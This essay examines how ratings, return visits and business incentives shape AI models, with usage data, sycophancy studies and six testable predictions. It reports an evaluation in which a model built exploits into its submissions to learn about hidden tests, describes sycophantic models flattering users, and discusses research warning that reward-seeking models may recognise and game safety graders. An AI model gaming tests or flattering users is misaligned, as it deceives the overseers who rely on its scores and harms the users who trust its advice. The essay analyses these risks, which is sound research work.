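Many people use assistants for things they can check. If they ask for a working spreadsheet and it doesn't work, praise for their formulas won't satisfy them for long. OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming studied 1.5 million conversations for *How people are using ChatGPT*. They classified 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as getting something done, such as drafting a text or writing a program, and 11% as personal expression or play. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), users are over twice as likely to give ChatGPT a task at work as they are elsewhere.

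Asking is still the largest category, though, and people can check a train time more easily than advice about a marriage. A check also protects users only if it measures what they want. Reward-seeking appeared in coding, where tests can score a model's work automatically. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its submissions to get information about a task's hidden tests. A user who sees all the tests pass may give a thumbs-up to a program that doesn't work.

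Feeds also earn more when people scroll for longer, whereas most people who ask an assistant a question want to finish quickly. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that books a doctor's appointment while the user does something else, so minutes in the app are useless as a measure of success. Each reply also costs the company money to compute, which makes a subscriber who gets her answer in two messages more profitable than one who needs ten.

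These incentives depend on how the company charges. Shirali describes a company that earns money each time someone uses its chatbot. Longer conversations suit both the company and a student who wants to learn, but not an engineer who wants a quick answer. A therapy chatbot could keep people talking by validating their feelings while delaying real progress. Advertising in ChatGPT creates a similar incentive to keep free users talking. Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication, says in UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted* that nobody wants to hurt children, and that the question is whether incentives and regulations allow companies to protect them.

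Assistants are also easier to leave than social networks, because nobody loses touch with friends by switching from ChatGPT to Gemini. In *Living with AI Companions*, about a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had given up chatbots altogether within a year. But easy switching helps users only if they leave for something better. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. OpenAI's "Code Orange" came after the company released a safer model that some staff thought users liked less. Competition forces developers to care about what users prefer, which makes assistants more accurate where users can recognise accuracy, but more flattering where they can't.

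### Do return visits show real value?

OpenAI argues that people come back to ChatGPT because it is useful. The two-selves model gives this argument some support, because in that model the impulsive self can keep someone scrolling, but the reflective self decides whether to open the app. A return visit is therefore a more deliberate choice than another ten minutes of use, and a better sign that the user benefits.

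Even in the model, a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, so she would still come back if a developer removed nine tenths of it.

The inference also requires that using the product doesn't change what life is like without it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that formal models of addiction include such a change and that their own model doesn't. Suppose an evening with an assistant is worth 5 to someone and an evening without it is worth 4, so she gains 1 by opening it. A year later she has stopped calling her friends, and the two evenings are worth 3 and 1. She now gains 2 by opening the assistant and comes back more reliably, although she is worse off whether she opens it or not.

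Some people do seem to become dependent in this way. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, some users consulted the model compulsively over 40 to more than 300 exchanges and became distressed about message limits. One asked, "should I shower or eat first?" If retention were the measure of satisfaction, these people would rank among Claude's most satisfied users. For ordinary users, the evidence that assistants displace other people is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants who talked to the sycophantic AI for three weeks were less satisfied with their social interactions, but found no significant change in how much time they spent with others.

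Return visits can also mislead without any loss of self-control, because people may misjudge how much they gain, and advice is hard to judge. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o, 75% followed its advice, but the advice didn't improve their wellbeing. Many bad weeks end without help, so someone who follows an assistant's advice during one may credit the assistant with the recovery and come back for more.

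OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. These figures don't settle whether people use ChatGPT more because it is useful, since more messages could also come from habit or dependence. Trying new kinds of task is better evidence of usefulness, because someone who only wanted reassurance would have little reason to try them. But OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so the number can't fall. The sample also covers only accounts opened from 15 October 2025 and activity until 31 May 2026, so the six-month figures can only include people who joined in the first six or seven weeks.

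Return visits are fairly good evidence that an assistant helped when people can see whether it did what they asked, but weak evidence when they came for emotional support or personal advice. A company that counts all visits together can't tell which kind is increasing.

### Six predictions

If the comparison holds where the features match, it leads to predictions that evidence could refute.

Short tests will approve some changes that longer tests would reject, most often changes to an assistant's personality. People notice charm immediately, while boredom and dependence take weeks to develop. The best evidence so far is that most of the extra appeal of warm models faded within a month, although the warm models stayed ahead. No published test of an assistant has shown a complete reversal, and Netflix's experience suggests that reversals will be uncommon. If 5% of approved personality changes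 would fail a six-month test, a developer who followed 60 of them would have a

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of finding at least one. Finding none would count heavily against the prediction.

One prediction is that users will give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, because they are often rating a reply about their own idea. Blind choices and ratings in experiments already suggest this. But nearly half of the people in the three-way choice preferred a neutral or challenging AI, and very warm models are less popular than moderately warm ones. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was still a little below the most appealing level, so we should expect developers who follow ratings to make their models somewhat warmer and then stop. The prediction about agreement would be wrong if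 users in ordinary A/B tests consistently gave higher ratings to a model that disagreed with them more often but was otherwise the same.

Ratings and return visits will match users' interests more closely for work they can check, such as computer programs, than for personal advice. Anthropic's data fit this prediction, since thumbs-ups fell well below average once people had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Researchers could test the prediction by asking people to rate programs and personal advice immediately and again three months later. It would be wrong if ratings of the programs changed as much as ratings of the advice, because being able to check the work would not have made the first ratings more reliable.

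Any measure that replaces ratings will develop its own fault. Facebook's points for meaningful interactions rewarded insults, and after OpenAI discouraged engagement bait, ChatGPT stopped asking some questions that a doctor would ask. AI models add a new way for measures to fail. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes about the grader, and that a reward-seeking model may score well on safety tests. A model could therefore pass a sycophancy test because it recognises the test. A developer could disprove this fear by using a new measure for two years and finding that a separate measure, kept out of training and launch decisions, improved just as much.

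Harm will be concentrated in a small group of users, and averages will hide it. Williams and colleagues found with simulated users that a model can encourage a vulnerable user while giving everyone else sensible answers, because it writes each reply for one person. Anthropic found that the rare conversations that could seriously undermine a user's judgement mostly involved people who repeatedly asked Claude to guide emotional decisions. The group at risk of milder problems may be much larger. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person came to want the model more while liking it less for every 11 who discussed emotional subjects with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one.

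Suppose 0.1% of users are worse off by a full standard deviation and nobody else changes. The average falls by 0.001 standard deviations, and detecting that would take

16 ÷ 0.001² = 16 million survey answers

in each group. If 2% of people respond, the company would have to ask 800 million people per group, as many as used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. A large randomised trial could refute the prediction by finding that the median user did about as badly as the average user.

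Finally, developers will replace most models before slow effects appear. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks in its first year. If an effect builds up with a half-life of one month, as workshop participants estimated for social media ranking, 80% of it would be visible after ten weeks. With a half-life of six months, only 24% would be. Longer tests are technically possible despite this schedule, since OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for 21 months. A developer could also test a training method instead of a single model, for example by giving a random group of users a series of models trained without user ratings. The prediction would be wrong if several developers published year-long comparisons of this kind.
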